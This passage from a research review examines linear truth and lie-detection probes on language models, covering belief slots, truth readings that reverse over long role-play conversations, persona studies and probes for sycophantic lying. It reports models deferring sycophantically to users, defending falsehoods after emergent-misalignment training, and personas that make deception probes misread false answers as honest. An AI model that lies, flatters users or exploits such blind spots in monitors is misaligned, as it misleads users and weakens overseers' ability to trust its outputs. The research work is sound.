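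The slot takes the same form whether the text states a belief or leaves the model to infer it. For example, the model has to infer Anna's belief from "Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but did not see it repainted red". In the models without instruction tuning, a subspace trained on stated beliefs kept at least 74% of its effect on inferred ones, and transfer in the other direction was similar. Changing who saw what altered 99% of the inferred beliefs and almost none of the stated ones. Steele and colleagues suggest that the lookback described by Prakash and colleagues fills the slot when a belief is inferred, while a stated belief enters it directly. They cite a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), for the claim that the slot and a shared router also serve counterfactual, fictional and past situations.

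This evidence is limited mostly by its stimuli. Steele and colleagues use a few sentence templates, a handful of colours and short names, with 72 to 96 test items per experiment, and they present the work as a controlled test of a mechanism. Their prompts for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models passed the preliminary accuracy checks on only one in five samples of items, although the transfer figures hardly varied between samples. The Qwen models also failed one of the router checks: swapping in the belief router should have changed nothing when the question already asked about belief, but it partly disrupted the answer. As with Zhu and colleagues' all-knowing reader, "reality" means what the prompt says is real. The prompts also ask the model about a character, so they don't show whether the same parts are at work when it answers as a character, as in the persona experiments.

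### What this means for where a probe reads

A probe that read the value slot perfectly at the word "blue" would output blue for both "Anna believes the cup is blue" and "In reality the cup is blue", because the slot doesn't record whether the colour is Anna's belief or a fact. This could be one reason why probes confuse a character's opinion with a fact. It might also apply to Alice's film reviews, where a probe could have compared the last word with a stored "positive" that wasn't marked as only her view, although nobody has tested that.

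The slot doesn't hold all the information at that token, however. Steele and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe to tell colour words in belief sentences from colour words in reality sentences, and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it was always right at every layer. So a probe can read whose view a sentence gives if it is trained to do so. Its success at the first layer suggests that it may rely on nearby words such as "believes". Training a probe only to read the value doesn't require it to pick up this information.

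The table shows how much depends on the token, using the text "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." followed by one of two incomplete sentences.

| Token where the probe reads | What the model has at that point |
|---|---|
| "blue" | the value blue and some trace of the word "believes", but nothing yet about red |
| "red" | the value red, with both colours now in the context |
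| the end of "Anna thinks the cup is" | the belief router, so the answer will be blue |
| the end of "The cup is" | usually the reality router, so the answer will be red |

A probe applied at "blue" can't detect that Anna is wrong, because the activation there can't depend on later words. It could if the sentences were in the opposite order. A probe that averages its scores over every token of a passage would combine scores from all of these states.

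Choosing the label takes as much care as choosing the position. As with "Alice thinks it is positive", if Anna is wrong about the cup, a probe at the end of "Anna thinks the cup is blue" should output true if it tracks whether the whole sentence is true, and false if it tracks whether the cup is blue.

In Steele and colleagues' prompts, the model completed a bare "The cup is" with the real colour between 75% and 100% of the time. In a story, a probe fitted on bare statements may therefore track what the prompt presents as real more closely than what Anna believes. This assumes that the truth direction is related to the reality router, and Steele and colleagues don't compare the two. A direct test would be to fit a truth probe on Marks and Tegmark's city statements, score "The cup is blue" after the two sentences about Anna's cup, and see whether swapping in the belief router raises the score.

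## Truth readings that reverse during a conversation

The prompts about Anna's cup were two sentences long, but a chat model's context can run to thousands of words. Many of these are the model's own earlier replies, which it processes again with every new message. If those replies have drifted into a role, a truth probe reads activations computed from the role-play. In January 2026, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, which tests whether a truth direction found without any conversation still separates true from false answers after one. It mostly does for general facts, but on the topic of the conversation it can score false answers higher than true ones.

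### Balanced questions and the margin score

The main model was Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned chat model from Google. Lampinen and colleagues balanced their yes/no questions so that "Yes" and "No" were right equally often, because otherwise a probe could do well by recognising the word "Yes". They had a language model write questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was right, and they removed ambiguous questions by hand. The generic questions cover basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions concern the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

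To score a question at some point in a conversation, the researchers add it as the next user message, fill in the reply once with "Yes" and once with "No", and read the activation at the answer word each time. Because they supply the answer instead of letting the model choose it, the probe can score both the right and the wrong one. The probe is a logistic regression fit to 90% of the generic questions, with the other 10% kept for testing. They apply the same probe at every turn, so changes in its scores can't come from refitting, which had produced misleading differences between prompts in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

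The margin score summarises how well the probe separates the answers. Let $\phi(q, a)$ be the probe's output for answer $a$ to question $q$ before $\sigma$ turns it into a probability, and let $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ be the right and wrong answers to question $q_i$. Then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{i} \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

The table works through a case with invented scores. (Only the question about qualia comes from the paper.)

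| Question and right answer | Start: right, wrong | Difference | End: right, wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you experience qualia? No | 3, −3 | 6 | −2, 1 | −3 |
| Do you lack feelings of your own? Yes | 2, −2 | 4 | −4, −1 | −3 |
| Do you dream between conversations? No | 2, −1 | 3 | 1, −1 | 2 |
| **Margin** | | **13** | | **−4** |

A negative margin means that, on balance, the probe scores the wrong answers higher than the right ones. In the second row, both answers end with negative scores, so the probe rates both false, but the margin reflects only that the right answer scores lower. Measuring the difference is useful because a long context can shift all the scores together, as it did in one of the conversations below, where the probe leaned towards "false" for every answer.

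Unlike accuracy, the margin is a sum over questions, so a few strongly reversed questions can make it negative while the probe still ranks most pairs correctly. A longer list of questions also gives a larger total.

### Opposite day

The first experiment used a short scripted exchange in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of the real answer to every question. The assistant agrees by saying the opposite, that it is not opposite day and that it won't do as asked. It then says that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun.

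With no conversation in the context, the probe separated right from wrong answers cleanly on the held-out questions. The announcement alone made this separation much worse, and the two worked examples reversed it, so that the false answers scored higher. A probe for ethical and unethical answers, fitted the same way, also reversed. The model's own accuracy fell too, from 99.0% to 11.8% on general facts and from 90.0% to 26.7% on questions about its identity.

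The model presumably still had the information that the sun is larger than the Earth. Lampinen and colleagues therefore suspect that the probe had learned something closer to the reply the context calls for. Later training rewards chat models for factual answers, so without any conversation that reply is the true one. The same ambiguity arose in the game with allies and rivals, where the probe fitted only on allies also reversed.

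Von Klinski and colleagues repeated two of their tests of a plain-statement probe on the same model, Gemma 3 27B, and the results depended heavily on the type of pressure, much as they had on Llama. The AUROC was 0.050 where the true answer broke a formatting instruction and 0.956 where worked examples favoured a wrong answer. In the test with worked examples, each question comes with a line giving its "factual assessment", so the prompt states the right answer just before the probe reads the reply. The probe may have favoured the true answer partly because the prompt had also asserted it. The high score may therefore overstate the probe's resistance to worked examples, which helped to reverse the opposite-day probe.

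### Refitting with opposite-day examples

For all the later experiments, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the probe after adding a second copy of each generic training question, placed after the opposite-day exchange and still labelled according to the facts.

As in the game with allies and rivals, this shows that the probe doesn't read the prescribed answer. The probe could still be reading any other property that coincides with truth both in the empty context and on opposite day.

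### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The researchers then replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. The first is part of a published exchange about whether an AI model is conscious, which Shanahan held with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) describes how he told the model, in a whisper, that no one would see its reply, and asked for a story about its situation. The model wrote about an AI that drops its mask with people it trusts, and after that it was willing to discuss its own consciousness at length. Lampinen and colleagues changed the name in the text to "Gemma". They had another language model write the second conversation, in which the assistant first describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian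 traditions) and eventually describes itself as a god. They added this one partly because the answers to its questions are less disputable than answers to questions about consciousness.

The table gives the percentage of questions Gemma answered correctly, with the refitted probe's margin beside it.

| Questions | Conversation | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy afterwards | Margin afterwards |
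|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | consciousness | 99.0% | 95.0% | roughly preserved |
| General facts | chakras | 99.0% | 95.0% | roughly preserved |
| Consciousness | consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | negative |
| Chakras | chakras | 77.8% | 0% | negative |

So opposite-day training did not protect the probe. A probe trained without the opposite-day examples behaved much the same in both conversations. The conversations therefore seem to change something other than the prescribed answer, whose influence on the probe the extra examples had removed.

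The evidence for a reversal is stronger for chakras than for consciousness. After the chakras conversation, Gemma answered every chakra question wrongly. The consciousness percentages are consistent with 19 of 22 questions right at the start and 8 at the end. If there were 22 questions, a model that guessed would get 8 or fewer right about one time in seven, so Gemma's answers may have become unreliable rather than reversed. The consciousness labels are also disputable, because they treat a denial of conscious experience as the factual answer.

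General facts may look more stable than they are, because Lampinen and colleagues chose which layer to read partly by how well a probe there classified generic questions after the target conversations. This favours layers where general facts are still classified correctly. Their check across layers reduces this concern, since general facts become reliably readable at about layers 24 to 26 and the relative order of the question sets is the same at every layer from there on.

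That check also shows that reading from the middle layers, which usually worked with the quirky models, doesn't help in these conversations. The reversal on topic questions appears at the first layer where the probe can read truth at all and lasts through the later layers.

Replaying a conversation with replies Gemma didn't write might produce unusual activations, since Gemma would have phrased the replies differently. To test this, the researchers sent the user's messages from the consciousness conversation to Gemma itself, changing them only as needed to fit its replies. The truth readings on the topic questions reversed in much the same way.

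### Two speakers, a confession and two stories

A long conversation might change a model's truth readings by supplying claims and arguments, or by putting the model in a role. Several further experiments provide evidence about these two explanations.

In a scripted dialogue, two language models argue about whether they are conscious, one for and one against. After a few turns, the probe's scores on consciousness questions swing back and forth depending on which side Gemma is playing. By then the context contains both sides' arguments, so if the scores reflected the accumulated case for either view, they should drift or settle instead of alternating with the speaker.

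The researchers also partly reversed the effect of the chakras conversation by adding one exchange. In it, the user says that the assistant has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its replies, and the scripted assistant then criticises its earlier claims. The margin for chakra questions moved well back towards the right answers but didn't recover completely. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts shrank, while accuracy on them barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.8%. The researchers speculate that playing a critic of its own replies makes the model less confident in the answers that follow.

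Finally, they replaced the role-play with fiction. The user asks for a science-fiction story, and the assistant writes one about either a civilisation inside the sun or a language model that shares Gemma's name and becomes conscious. The probe's scores on related questions hardly changed after the story about the sun. They shifted somewhat more after the one about the language model, but still much less than in the role-play conversations.

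One would expect this if the reading depends on who the model is speaking as. Someone who has just written a story about people living in the sun should still say no when asked whether people live there, but an assistant that calls itself a god has made the claim in its own voice.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the stories and the conversations differ in more than their framing. None of the conversations corresponds to the sun story, and neither story repeats the assistant's claims over many turns. A closer test would present the chakras conversation, word for word, as a story the assistant had written about somebody else.

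### Model size, Qwen3 and CCS

Among smaller versions of Gemma 3, the 12-billion-parameter model showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little reliable change. Lampinen and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether size itself matters or whether the smallest model makes less use of its context. Laurito and colleagues offered a similar guess about why Alice's prejudice affected the probes on Chinchilla but not on Mistral-7B. A probe's performance on a small model may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on a large one.

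The only test outside the Gemma family used Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. Its probes for factuality and ethics also reversed on opposite day, though more noisily. The researchers couldn't repeat the longer conversations because the model had no reliable reading to reverse. Even with no conversation beforehand, it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly, which is about what guessing would give. The opposite-day result therefore holds for two families of models, but the evidence for the more surprising reversal during long conversations comes only from Gemma 3.

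The researchers also ran CCS, which needs no labels, 100 times at Gemma's middle layer. They kept the 70 runs that classified held-out generic questions with at least 90% accuracy. This selection also fixed which end of each probe counted as true, so later scores could fall below 50%. After the long conversations, many of the 70 runs did worse than chance even on generic questions, despite having been selected for accuracy on them. The labelled probe still classified those questions well.

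### Steering before the answer

A probe on the answer word is applied after the model has chosen that word, so it can't be used to influence the choice. To test whether the effect of interventions also changes during a conversation, Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token just before the answer, to predict whether "Yes" or "No" is correct. Adding this direction to the activations should push the model towards "Yes".

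With no conversation in the context, it did roughly that. After the chakras conversation, the same push made the model more likely to answer "No" to chakra questions. On consciousness questions, the effect was similar with and without the conversation. So an intervention that works on short prompts, or even in one long conversation, may not work the same way in another conversation.

This experiment doesn't test whether the truth readings affect behaviour, because it uses a different direction at a different token. The researchers list this among their limitations, along with the small number of conversations and the lack of any known mechanism. They also can't rule out that the question itself affects the reading. When "Do you experience qualia?" is followed by "Yes", the assistant has just claimed to be conscious, and that may be enough to move the model into a different role.

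### What the refitted probe may be reading

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play, in which the activations adjust to the part the model is playing while its underlying knowledge stays the same. The argument between the two speakers and the partial recovery after the confession both support this interpretation, but neither experiment finds the supposedly unchanged knowledge. In the game with allies and rivals, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial did find the model's knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues do not report an equivalent probe, fitted to correctly labelled topic questions from several such conversations and tested on a new one.

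The design of the refitted probe suggests a more specific explanation. In opposite day, the prescribed answer differs from the truth, but the speaker's sincere answer would still match it. The assistant who says that the Earth is larger than the sun is playing a game, and both parties know the real answer. The table shows a question whose right answer is "No".

| Context | True answer | Prescribed answer | Speaker's sincere view |
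|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | No | No | No |
| Opposite day | No | Yes | No |
| Assistant has seriously claimed the opposite | No | Yes | Yes |

The refitted probe's training data contain only the contexts in the top two rows, where truth and the speaker's sincere view always agree. In the bottom row they disagree, and the probe gave the answer in the last column. It would then be following what this report calls an attributed belief, in this case the assistant character's. This would also explain why readings on general facts did not reverse, since an assistant that claims to be a god can still believe that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum.

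One result on the same model does not fit this explanation well. Von Klinski and colleagues repaired their probe in much the same way, then told Gemma 3 27B to be, for example, a staunch flat-earther. The flat-earther's sincere view is false, so a probe for the speaker's view should reverse. Instead, its AUROC was 0.945 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, and 0.900 when true and false answers both followed the persona's prompt.

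The two studies differ in several ways that could account for this. Von Klinski and colleagues used a one-line description and a single question, and they leave drift over longer conversations to future work. A short description may influence a model less than a long dialogue. That would fit with *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, which includes historical personas and finds that lighter ways of inducing a persona commit a model less to the persona's claims. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe also reads the token that closes the reply instead of the answer word. Running their probe over the replayed conversations would be an obvious next step.

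### Asking again without any role-play

A probe's score can also change when the user only asks again. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) fitted a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a short factual question was right, using last-layer activations averaged over the answer's tokens. Tran then kept the probe fixed while the user asked the model to answer again, agreed with its answer, or said the answer was wrong, sometimes suggesting another.

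When asked to answer trivia questions again, Qwen2.5-7B kept 81 wrong answers. These covered 80 distinct questions, and the probe's score rose on 79 of them. The score also rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and fell when it switched from right to wrong. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps rather than truth. The evidence for this is the rise on answers that stayed wrong, since a truth probe's score should also rise when the model corrects an answer and fall when it abandons a right one.

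That rise could come partly from overfitting. Tran's main analysis tracks the same questions used to fit the probe, usually about 200. A probe with thousands of weights can learn to give the wrong answers to those questions very low scores, and a slightly different activation on the next turn would then tend to score higher. When Tran repeated the analysis on questions the probe had not seen, the pattern held on Qwen2.5-7B but not on four other models. On Llama-3-8B, it appeared only after the answers were trimmed.

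## Personas, role-play and what the probe still reads as true

Tran's users gave the model no role, while the conversations that reversed the readings on Gemma 3 combined a role with many turns. Sturgeon, Africa and Black studied the role by itself in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026). They had models speak as historical people such as Darwin or Thucydides, whose false beliefs researchers can list in advance, and checked whether a truth probe came to score those beliefs as true. Under ordinary role-play the scores barely rose, which looks like the opposite of what happened on Gemma 3.

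### Darwin's errors and other people's

Ten of the 15 personas are real people, and five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist or a 1930s radio engineer. For each one, a language model wrote 120 false claims that the person would have believed and 120 false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin's first list includes the claim that light travels through the aether (an invisible medium that physicists of his day thought filled space), and his second includes the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. A probe that tracks truth should score the two lists alike, while a probe that tracks the character's beliefs should score the first list higher.

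The researchers used four methods to create a persona, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest was a prompt describing the person, their period and the limits of their knowledge. Another put up to 32 questions about the person's life, with first-person answers, into the context without naming the person. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 replies in character. Character training started from a written description of the character's voice and outlook, trained the model to prefer replies that fit the description over its ordinary ones, and then trained it on self-descriptions written as the character.

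With the prompt, Llama answered as the character every time it was asked for its name, birthplace or occupation. It did so 98.4% of the time after persona fine-tuning, but only about half the time with 32 biographical answers in the context.

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a version of the model on bad medical advice, which produces emergent misalignment. This version gave misaligned answers to 6% of a set of open-ended questions. They scored it on different falsehoods, including denials of historical atrocities.

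### Measuring belief with a probe and with questions

The probe is a logistic regression fitted to Marks and Tegmark's plain statements. It reads the last token of each claim, which the researchers put in the user's message. Its raw score $s$ (before $\sigma$) has no natural scale, and chat formatting shifts it. They therefore rescaled it using the average raw scores of false and true statements, $m_F$ and $m_T$:

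$$z = \frac{s - m_F}{m_T - m_F}, \qquad \text{lift} = z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}}$$

On this scale, 0 is a typical falsehood and 1 a typical truth. Suppose $m_F = -4$ and $m_T = 4$. A claim with a raw score of −1 maps to 0.375. If training raises its raw score to −0.6, it moves to 0.425, an increase of 0.05. Because fine-tuning can also rotate the truth direction, the researchers fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model before rescaling.

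Two further tests, from Slocum and colleagues' (2025) work on how deeply models believe facts implanted by fine-tuning, measure behaviour. In the challenge test, the researchers write the false claim into the model's own reply, and the user then answers "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second model judges whether the next reply defends the claim. In the reasoning test, the user asks a question whose answer depends on the claim. For the claim about the aether, the question could be whether light needs a medium to cross empty space.

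The table gives the main results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Probe lift | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The three lifts measure different things. For persona fine-tuning, the lift is how far the era's false beliefs rose. For character training, it is how much more the false beliefs rose than matched claims the person would have rejected. For emergent misalignment, it is the average for the two of 13 kinds of claim that moved most, which were denials of atrocities and praise for the people responsible. Among the other kinds, claims from conspiracy theories rose by 0.16 and endorsements of violence by 0.03.

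The emergently misaligned model often defended false claims of all 13 kinds, including plain factual errors, on which the probe's reading rose by only 0.01. A model's willingness to defend a claim can therefore shift while the probe's reading barely changes.

The amount of training does not explain the difference between role-play and emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues trained one model to be Ada Lovelace and another on bad medical advice, using 7,049 examples for each. The lift was 0.17 for the Lovelace model and 0.44 for the misaligned model. The Lovelace model defended 3.3% of its claims, while the misaligned model defended 45.8%.

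After persona fine-tuning, the model defended 64.9% of true claims that the person would have accepted, 14.2% of the person's false beliefs and 0.5% of the matched falsehoods. It often gave up a false belief without leaving the role. The paper's online summary includes an exchange in which the model, as Darwin, asserts the aether theory and then admits under challenge that he is no physicist and spoke too confidently. The researchers interpret such retreats as weak commitment to the belief. But the defend rate also partly reflects the character's temperament. The persona prompt describes Darwin as modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty, so a model that fully shared his beliefs might also back down.

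### A large gap with little movement

Sturgeon and colleagues also report figures that look much larger. These measure the "protection gap", the difference between the change in the era's false beliefs and the change in the matched falsehoods. At layer 56 the gap is +0.86 for the prompt, +0.46 for the 32 biographical answers, +0.93 for persona fine-tuning and +0.56 for character training. It is positive for nearly every persona under each method.

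These gaps are in raw probe units. If typical truths and falsehoods were eight units apart, as in the example above, a gap of 0.93 would be 0.12 on the rescaled axis. A gap can also appear without any rise in the believed claims' scores. The table shows average changes in raw score at layer 30.

| Kind of statement | Persona prompt | Persona fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, true in any era | −2.38 | −2.55 |
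| Trivial falsehoods | −1.99 | −2.11 |
| True, and the person would accept it | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| False, and the person would reject it | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| False, and the person would believe it | −0.91 | −0.07 |

Fine-tuning lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, and the gap arose because scores for the person's false beliefs fell least. On the rescaled axis, these beliefs scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, while truths the person would have accepted scored 0.86. The lift was 0.05, so the false beliefs must have scored about 0.38 before the model took on any persona.

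The sizes in this table deserve little weight, because the probe's accuracy in chat format depends heavily on the layer. On Llama, a probe fitted to plain text still ranked true chat-format statements above false ones at layer 56 (AUROC 0.92), but it did no better than chance from layer 24 to layer 30. The +0.124 gap for character training comes from layer 30, and the corresponding gap at layer 56 is +0.201.

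It is also unclear how much of the gap depends on the persona. With 32 answers about the right person, the gap at layer 30 was 0.88. With answers drawn from other people's biographies it was 0.67, and with neutral encyclopaedia-style facts about 0.33. The right person's biography increases the gap, but most of the gap appears without it. Going from 10 answers to 32 raised the rate at which Llama took on the identity from 25% to 50% but left the gap at 0.88. On Qwen 3 8B, only the right biographies produced a positive gap.

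### What the character would endorse

To test whether the gap is only the truth probe picking up what the person would say, Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to tell the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones. It was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The truth probe's average scores were similar for believed falsehoods (−1.10) and rejected ones (−0.97), and both were far below the +0.41 for the era's accepted truths. The activations therefore contain information that separates Darwin's errors from other errors, but the truth probe mostly doesn't use it.

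The probe could be detecting outdated theories rather than a representation of Darwin's views. The believed falsehoods are theories that people once held, whereas the instructions for generating the rejected ones asked for some invented historical events.

Character training may bring the two signals closer together. When the researchers removed the endorsement direction from the activations of the character-trained Llama, 61% of the protection gap remained. The gap's size also depends heavily on the probe. At layer 56 it was 0.201 with a refitted probe, 0.04 with the original probe and its original scale, and 0.39 with the original direction and a new scale. All three are positive, so character training probably moves the model's truth readings towards the character's beliefs, but by an uncertain amount. Character training also lowered the readings of modern truths that the era rejected,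 while the lighter methods did not. After character training, the model denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than before.

### Why role-play reversed the readings in one study and not the other

In the conversation study by Lampinen and colleagues, false answers ended up scoring higher than true ones on the topic under discussion. The two studies differ in many ways.

| | Persona study | Conversation study |
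|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Source of the role | prompt, biographical answers or training | replayed dialogue |
| Text the probe scores | a claim in the user's message | "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's reply |
| Token the probe reads | last token of the claim | the answer word |
| Subject | beliefs of the character's era | what the assistant has been talking about |

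Whether a probe works at all depends heavily on which token it reads. Von Klinski and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a persona prompt and applied a probe fitted to plain statements. At the last token of the reply, the probe ranked true answers above false ones with an AUROC of 0.607. When they fitted and read it at the marker that closes the reply, the AUROC was 0.898. The persona study read the last token, and a weak probe there could make a persona's influence look small. But its probe did register emergent misalignment at that token, so it could detect a shift. An AUROC of 0.607 also means the probe separated true from false answers only weakly, whereas a reversal would put the AUROC well below 0.5.

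Another worry is where the claim appears. A model playing Darwin may treat a sentence in the user's message as something a visitor has said, to which Darwin hasn't agreed. Von Klinski and colleagues object that this leaves it unclear whether the model would make the claim itself. Sturgeon and colleagues say that placing the claims in the assistant's turn didn't significantly change their results, but the appendix they cite gives figures only for a different check. Von Klinski and colleagues' own test is better evidence because every claim in it is the assistant's reply, and the readings of their repaired probe didn't reverse there either.

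A difference in subject could explain why general facts kept their readings in the conversation study, but it can't be the whole explanation. The shape of the Earth is central to a flat-earther's beliefs, yet the repaired probe still scored 0.992 on Llama and 0.854 on Gemma 3 27B on questions about it when both answers were placed after the flat-earther prompt.

The Gemma figure also shows that the choice of model doesn't cause a reversal by itself. But role-play weakened the probe more on Gemma than on Llama, and none of these studies replayed the long conversations to Llama. The combination of Gemma and long dialogue might therefore matter, even though neither is enough alone.

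That leaves the replayed dialogue. Two other tests also replay a dialogue. The 32 biographical answers moved the readings only slightly, and the repaired probe scored 1.000 with Gemma 3 on von Klinski and colleagues' worked examples, in which the assistant gives a wrong answer in nearly all of 16 rounds. The assistant doesn't discuss the subject of the probe's questions in either of these dialogues, but in the chakras conversation it makes claims about that subject for many turns.

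The explanation that best fits these results is that readings reverse when the model has committed itself to a view, in its own voice and at some length, and the probe is then applied to questions about that view. A one-line prompt naming a character who holds a view contains no such commitment. This is an inference from several experiments that were not designed to be compared. A direct test would tell Gemma 3 in one line that it believes in chakras, then score the conversation study's chakra questions with that study's own probe. If the readings still reversed, the long dialogue would not be necessary for the reversal.

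### True and false answers under one persona prompt

The persona study has no pairs of opposite answers to the same question. Von Klinski and colleagues built 1,486 such pairs for each of three models, 8,916 responses in all. Their 15 personas come from real life (an astrologer), fiction (a Party member from Orwell's *1984*) and history (a medieval physician). For each question they kept a true answer that the model gave as a helpful assistant and a false one that it gave in character. They count the false answer as a lie even if the character would sincerely believe it, because the user receives the same false information either way.

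If each answer follows the prompt that produced it, every false answer comes after a persona prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting role-play. To prevent this, the researchers use what they call shared-persona prefill. They write the true and the false answer, in turn, into the assistant's reply after the same persona prompt. As a control, they also place both after the helpful-assistant prompt.

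The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for some of the probes, most of which earlier researchers had designed to detect lies or deception.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer with its own prompt | Both with the persona prompt | Both with the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.766 |
| Plain statements in chat layout | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
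| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' repaired probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

The score of the probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" drops from 0.901 to 0.328 when the persona prompt precedes both answers. A score below 0.5 means the probe ranks the character's false answers as more honest than the true ones. The unusual pairing of answer and prompt can't be the cause, because the true answers in the middle column are as out of place as the false ones in the last column, where the same probe scores 0.991. The reversal makes sense if the reply takes the character's point of view, because a flat-earther who says the Earth is round is lying.

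Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that probes fail here mainly because they track obedience to instructions or the likelihood of the text. Their figures fit this only partly. The probe fitted to true and false replies to the same prompt scored 0.032 on their obedience test, in which the true answer breaks a formatting rule about brackets, but 0.901 with the persona prompt. Breaking a formatting rule is probably a different kind of disobedience from stepping out of character. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the obedience test and two others, including one for likelihood, but scored 0.171 with the shared persona prompt. Neither explanation seems to account for that failure.

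The third test concerns beliefs directly. In the prompt, the model is playing Nora, who privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, and its reply may agree or disagree with her. The probe then scores "42" and "13" as answers. Six of the nine earlier probes, counting one adapted version, scored above 0.7 on Llama. But a probe fitted to plain statements in chat layout scored 0.000 on Gemma 3 and 1.000 on Gemma 4. All the items have much the same form, so a single irrelevant cue could decide every one of them and produce a perfect score.

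The repaired probe also did well with the shared prompt on Gemma 4, scoring 0.988. However, every true answer comes from the ordinary assistant and every false one from the character, so a probe that detected the assistant's style instead of truth could also score highly. In the researchers' example, the assistant appeals to "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus" about the Moon landing, while the conspiracy theorist says it is obvious that the government faked it. The repaired probe's results on tests with plain one-word or numerical answers make this explanation less likely, but ruling it out would require testing the probe on true answers in the character's style.

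The repaired probe did worst on fictional characters on every model. With the shared prompt on Llama, its lowest scores were 0.892 for a Harry Potter wizard and 0.894 for a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation. On Gemma 3, the wizard's score was 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the training text describes these worlds so fully that facts about them mix with facts about the real one. By contrast, the medieval physician and the Ptolemaic astronomer both scored 0.998 on Llama, which agrees with the persona study's finding that historical errors still rank well below true statements during role-play.

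### Probes for five kinds of truth

If models represent "Frodo carried the One Ring" as true, a truth probe may well have trouble with a character who lives in a fictional world. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) distinguish five kinds of truth: truth by definition, empirical fact, logical inference, fictional truth and ethical judgement. They fitted a probe for each kind on Llama 3.3 70B's activations, averaged over the tokens of the assistant's reply.

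Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of truth and worked well on the other four. So a probe trained only on facts about the real world also scores true statements about novels and films as true. That is reasonable when a user asks about *The Lord of the Rings*, but it makes the probe a poor guide to real-world truth when the model speaks as a resident of Middle-earth.

The probes failed on two kinds of dishonesty, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One is sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a message from a user who described their expertise and stated an answer. They looked for cases where the model dropped its first answer for the user's. Here is one simplified pair.

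| | Model's first answer | User's answer | Model's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest case | A | A | A |
| Sycophantic case | A | D | D |

The final answer agrees with the user in both rows. A probe that follows the model's own knowledge should separate the two rows, while one that follows the user's claim would rate both as true and score about 0.5, which is close to what the probes scored.

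It is less certain that the model lied. The invented users include a physics professor at Stanford and a biologist at Harvard Medical School, and a model might sensibly change its mind when such a person disagrees. Llama deferred to the user in only 8.5% of cases, and did so more often when it had been unsure of its first answer, as one would expect if it were taking advice. The results were similar for questions the model had first answered correctly, but people also abandon correct answers when an expert contradicts them. If the model did change its mind, the probe's reading may accurately reflect what it represents after the user's message.

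Further training as a chat assistant seems to widen the difference. Probes fitted to the other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The Qwen models showed the same pattern only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. It would also fit Schouten and colleagues' result on OLMo, where instruction tuning made the probe's readings depend more on what the prompt asserts.

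### Comparing probe directions

Probes at right angles can still sort texts in the same way, as in the dispute about Roger's twenty probes, so Ying and colleagues replace the ordinary cosine with a better measure of whether two probes have learned the same thing. They weight the comparison by how much the test activations vary in each direction. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance of those activations and $w_A$ and $w_B$ for the two probes' directions,

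$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Suppose there are only two components, with variances of 1 and 0.0001. The directions $(1, 10)$ and $(1, -10)$ have an ordinary cosine of −0.98, so they look almost opposite. But their weighted cosine is $(1 - 0.01)/(1 + 0.01) = 0.98$, and the two probes sort nearly all texts the same way, because the component on which they disagree hardly varies.

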